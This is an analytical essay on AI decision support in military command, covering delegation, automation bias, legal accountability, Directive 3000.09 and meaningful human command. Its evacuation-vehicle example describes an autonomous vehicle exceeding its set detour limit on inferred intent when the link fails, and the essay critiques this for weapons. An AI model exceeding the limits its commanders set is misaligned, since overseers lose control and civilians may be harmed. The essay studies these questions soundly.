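Faster answers can also move decisions from the brigade to the division. If the division takes 20 minutes to answer a question and the enemy's guns move every 15 minutes, the brigade has to decide for itself. Once the division can answer in one minute, the brigade keeps the decision only if the division commander holds back. That is harder for a commander whose career suffers whenever a subordinate makes a mistake.

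Outside the United States, Switzerland's defence ministry formally adopted a framework in 2025 that separates command, leadership and management. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* uses the framework to show that mission command depends on doctrine, a culture of trust, and how an organisation works. A Swiss brigade could have the right doctrine and still fail to use it because its officers fear blame or its software sends every decision upwards. Under this approach, commanders would centralise more or less according to the mission, but the framework's adoption doesn't show whether they will do so once AI gives them more to watch.

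The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that delegation is worth protecting. Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical advantage over Russia's more rigid forces early in the invasion. Ukraine was also defending its own territory, so command style probably explains only part of the difference. These observations were also not a test of AI.

Automation bias can centralise authority even if senior commanders never interfere. If every brigade uses the same model with the same settings, brigade commanders will formally be free to choose, but many will choose alike, and whoever configured the model will have shaped all their decisions.

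When jamming cuts the network, a brigade has to make decisions alone, regardless of its doctrine. If its commander has spent months asking the division for permission because the answer always came within a minute, the brigade will make its first independent decisions during a battle.

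## Which decisions should people keep, and who answers for them?

Software can move a decision from a brigade to a division, or from an officer to a machine, but commanders stay accountable for what they delegate. A headquarters therefore has to choose which parts of the decision-making workload to remove and which to leave with a person.

### What to hand over

A common answer is that machines should take the clerical load and people should keep responsibility for the use of force. An officer loses little by no longer copying coordinates between systems. Responsibility for a strike is more useful to keep, because an officer who may have to explain the strike to a superior, a court or a bereaved family has a reason to check the decision again. Responsibility cannot motivate software in this way, and punishing software would achieve nothing.

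But it is hard to say where clerical work ends. Even software that only sorts reports can leave out the one about families sheltering near the crossing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) point out that decision-support systems also frame the military problem and its possible solutions. They can therefore influence what a commander considers militarily necessary.

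Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 388 academic, military and institutional documents in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*. They think these systems relieve people of processing information and generating options, but leave them mostly validating the machine's options, with less control over the result. They relied on documents and did not measure officers at work, so they can't show how often this happens.

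A more practical test is what happens if the machine is wrong, and whether anyone can undo the damage. For the division at the river, this test might lead to the following arrangement.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| When a convoy uses the bridge | Trucks wait | Software, and an officer can change it |
| Where to send a drone for another look | A wasted flight | Software |
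| Whether to hold a strike because the target's image is old | The target may escape or keep firing | Software, and an officer can override it |
| Whether to fire at a howitzer beside a farm | Civilians may die | An officer |
| How many soldiers to risk in the crossing | Soldiers die or the crossing fails | The commander |

Under this arrangement, software is allowed to stop a strike but not to start one. However, while a strike on a howitzer is on hold, the howitzer may kill soldiers at the bridge. The officer can therefore override the software, and then answers for that decision.

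### Could handing over lethal decisions save lives?

Requiring a person to make every lethal decision can also get people killed. An officer may have no time to assess an incoming missile, which is why even Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepted a high level of automation against large missile attacks. Another reason for automation is to keep people away from the fighting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that sending robots to the front and pulling people back makes economic and moral sense. After a two-seat American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

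The rescue is a good argument for aircraft without crews, but not yet for machines that choose targets, because a pilot on the ground could still choose them by remote control. The case for letting the machine choose starts when jamming cuts the link between pilot and aircraft. CSIS notes that most of today's drones crash or drift off course when that happens.

Machines might also make fewer mistakes. Suppose tired officers wrongly attack five of every 100 targets and software wrongly attacks two. Leaving the decision to officers would then mean three more wrongful attacks per 100 targets, which would be hard to justify to the victims by saying that a person had decided. But somebody would first have to measure both rates on the same targets, against an enemy trying to deceive the software. A fault in the software could also affect every headquarters that uses it.

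The argument from moral injury is weaker. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Letting software choose the targets might spare forty officers from approving strikes that would trouble them for years. But someone still has to switch the software on, and that person may feel responsible for deaths they had no chance to prevent. Distress can also be a warning. If several officers are deeply troubled by what they are approving, the commander should find out why before trying to spare them the distress. Rotating officers and letting them refuse to approve strikes would relieve some of it while leaving the decision with people.

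The case for handing lethal decisions to AI is good where people are too slow, the targets are objects such as missiles, and the area is small enough for an officer to supervise. The case is much less convincing for a list of buildings that do not need to be struck immediately.

### What the law expects of a commander

The main treaty rules are in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

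How much checking is feasible depends on the situation. Officers who have just found a howitzer that moves every 15 minutes can't check as much as officers who have had a building on a list for years. But a headquarters can create its own time pressure by taking on ten times as many targets as its staff can check. It would be strange if an army could reduce its legal duties by speeding up its software, since it could have attacked fewer targets that day. But the treaty sets no minimum time for checking a target, so a court would have to decide whether the time pressure was avoidable.

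Courts judge commanders by whether their decisions were reasonable given the information they had, not by the outcome. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg held that General Lothar Rendulic's destruction of property was not criminal, because he had acted on his judgement of the situation and the information available to him. In the Galić case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available".

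This reasonable commander standard would probably protect someone who relied on a well-tested tool that failed unexpectedly, but it wouldn't protect someone who knew the tool kept failing. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must disregard a system whose output is consistently wrong and stop using it as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if a higher headquarters has ordered its use.

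A commander can only have such doubts if someone provides the evidence. Many AI systems can't show how they reached a recommendation, so their test record may be the best guide to whether to trust them. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders be told how each system was trained and tested and what its risks are. They also predict that better tools will raise expectations of certainty, which could make some commanders too cautious and others too reliant on the tools.

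Commanders can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. Trabucco and Larsen conclude this about Israel's Gospel system because officers at several levels authorise its targets. They are right about who has the duty, but a court may still be unable to convict anyone, because war crimes generally require more than an honest mistake. If one officer trusted the database, a second trusted the software and a third trusted both colleagues, perhaps none of them committed a crime, although their state may still owe compensation. This could also happen before AI, but software gives more people something to rely on.

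### Is a recommendation a weapon?

Another safeguard applies before a war starts. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. There is no consensus on whether this requirement covers software that only makes recommendations.

The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, whose work Trabucco and Larsen discuss, thinks it can, and proposes four tests: whether the software could make it harder for a state to obey the law of war, is integral to military decisions, provides intelligence a commander can act on, and contributes directly or indirectly to harm. A program that recommends which howitzers to shell would probably meet all four. One that schedules traffic over a bridge would probably not, although it could still affect the battle.

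Trabucco and Larsen reply that states could address many of the same concerns through the tests they run when buying software, which could include a legal review designed for systems that aren't weapons. This may be quicker than settling what Article 36 means. But ordinary acceptance tests mostly establish whether the software works, and a program can work as specified while encouraging officers to stop checking. The review would need to test the officers and the software together, and do so again after major updates. It would also have to include old and faulty data, or it would miss the problem reported at Minab.

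U.S. policy has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or very large attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select objects, not people, as targets. That is close to the case where handing over the decision makes most sense.

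Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what an "appropriate" level is or who determines it. The vagueness lets the Pentagon treat a missile interceptor differently from a drone that hunts vehicles, but also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by about 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) called for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new version seems to have been publicly reported since then, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

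The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Maven recommends a target, a person approves it, and a separate weapon hits it, so the Pentagon can apply the directive to the weapon without applying it to the software that recommended the target. A legislative provision in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. That requirement wouldn't cover the software if the directive doesn't apply to it, because the Pentagon wouldn't need a waiver.

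CSIS wants the definition to include software that commands weapons and directs forces. This would close part of the gap, but the wording CSIS proposes still covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software in Maven's role would not be covered as long as an officer approved each target, even if that took two seconds. CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would be much broader. The Pentagon could instead write a separate rule for systems that recommend targets, specifying what the approving officer must be able to check.

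### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, also disputed who sets the limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a company shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

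*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the June memorandum to this dispute. The White House adopted much of the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system their people depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

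The Pentagon has a good point about reliability, because a headquarters can't plan a river crossing with software that its supplier might switch off halfway. So does Anthropic, because the developer may know better than the buyer where a model fails. A government could address both concerns by prohibiting remote shutdown and requiring the supplier to disclose known weaknesses before a contract starts. Neither side's position settled what to do about AI recommendations. Claude was already running inside Maven, and Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons didn't rule out that use because a person formally approved each strike.

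### Control or command?

Many proposals for autonomous weapons call for meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines this as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene in what the system does. The operator needs enough information and time to understand the situation, and the system must be predictable and well tested.

Hepworth and colleagues think this demands too much supervision. The enemy can jam a constant link, and waiting for an operator slows the machine down. Hepworth's team prefers meaningful human command, which extends mission command to machines. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to proceed within them.

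They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery, but enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send aircraft. The commander instead uses an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The first is fast but exposed, the second is partly hidden by trees, and the third is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

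On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. This is within its limit, so it just reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but the link fails. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway through. The soldier reaches the hospital.

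This is a sensible result for an evacuation. On an hour's drive, 5 percent is 3 minutes and 7 percent is 4 minutes 12 seconds, so the vehicle exceeded its limit by little more than a minute. Waiting for the link to return might have taken longer. The commander had also kept the hardest choice, which was to accept a slower journey for the wounded soldier to protect the rest of the unit.

But the late approval gave the commander little control, because a refusal would have come after the vehicle had left the planned route. The order also didn't specify what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle inferred it from the commander's intent, as a good sergeant might.

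The same reasoning would be dangerous with a weapon. Suppose an armed drone may attack a rocket launcher only if the launcher is at least 500 metres from any house. It finds one 350 metres from a house, and the link fails. The intent to stop the rockets is as clear as the intent to save the soldier. But if the drone treats the 500-metre limit as flexible, it may kill a family whom the commander meant to protect. Directive 3000.09 is stricter, requiring a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended.

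Meaningful human command therefore needs a limit and a rule for what a machine may do when nobody answers. Without an answer, the evacuation vehicle might be allowed to add a delay of up to 15 percent, while the drone would not be allowed to go closer than 500 metres. The order should also specify whether the limit applies to each delay or to their total. If the 7 percent came on top of the earlier slowdown, the total was 9 or 10 percent.

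With such rules, command seems the better model for moving supplies, searching an area or updating a plan, where constant supervision would use up the time the machine saves. For strikes that could kill civilians, the extra supervision is usually worth the time it takes. Hepworth and colleagues also want the military unit as a whole to be accountable. This reflects how units work, but it could make it harder to say which person should answer for a badly chosen limit.

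### Blame without power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

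Suppose a captain on the night shift has 36 seconds to approve each target. The software recommends a building, the screen doesn't show when the image was taken, and the captain's superior has complained about delays. The captain approves, and the building turns out to be a clinic. An inquiry that found only that a human made the final decision would be accurate, but it would punish the captain and leave the next one working under the same conditions.

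Approval is real authority only if the officer could have stopped a bad strike. To do that, the captain needs information that would reveal the mistake, time to examine it, enough competence to recognise what it means, and freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, the approval is a formality. The chance that the captain stops a bad strike is:

P = I × T × C × F

I is the chance that the necessary information is available, T the chance that there is then time to examine it, C the chance that the captain then recognises the mistake, and F the chance that the captain then refuses. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, their product P is about 32 percent. Perfect training would raise P only to 36 percent, but always having enough time would raise it to 65 percent.

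Published criteria for human control include some of these conditions. Trabucco and Larsen cite a British group called Article 36, which asks for adequate information, a positive action by a person, and accountability. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control adds time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack. Trabucco and Larsen doubt that the 20-second checks reported for Lavender fulfil the purpose of requiring a positive action. A way to abort the attack is also not enough if officers damage their careers by using it.

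The four conditions also help to identify who should answer for a mistake besides the person who approved it.

| What the officer lacked | Who could have provided it |
|---|---|
| Information | The people who maintain the target records and design the screen |
| Time | The commander who set the number of strikes |
| Competence | The people who trained the officer and assigned them to the post |
| Freedom to refuse | Superiors who punished delay |

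This doesn't excuse an officer who had all four and didn't look, or who knew the checks were only a formality and told nobody. To tell these cases apart, an army could record the age of the newest image, the time spent on each approval, and who set the day's target count. It could also record every refusal and what then happened to the officer who refused.
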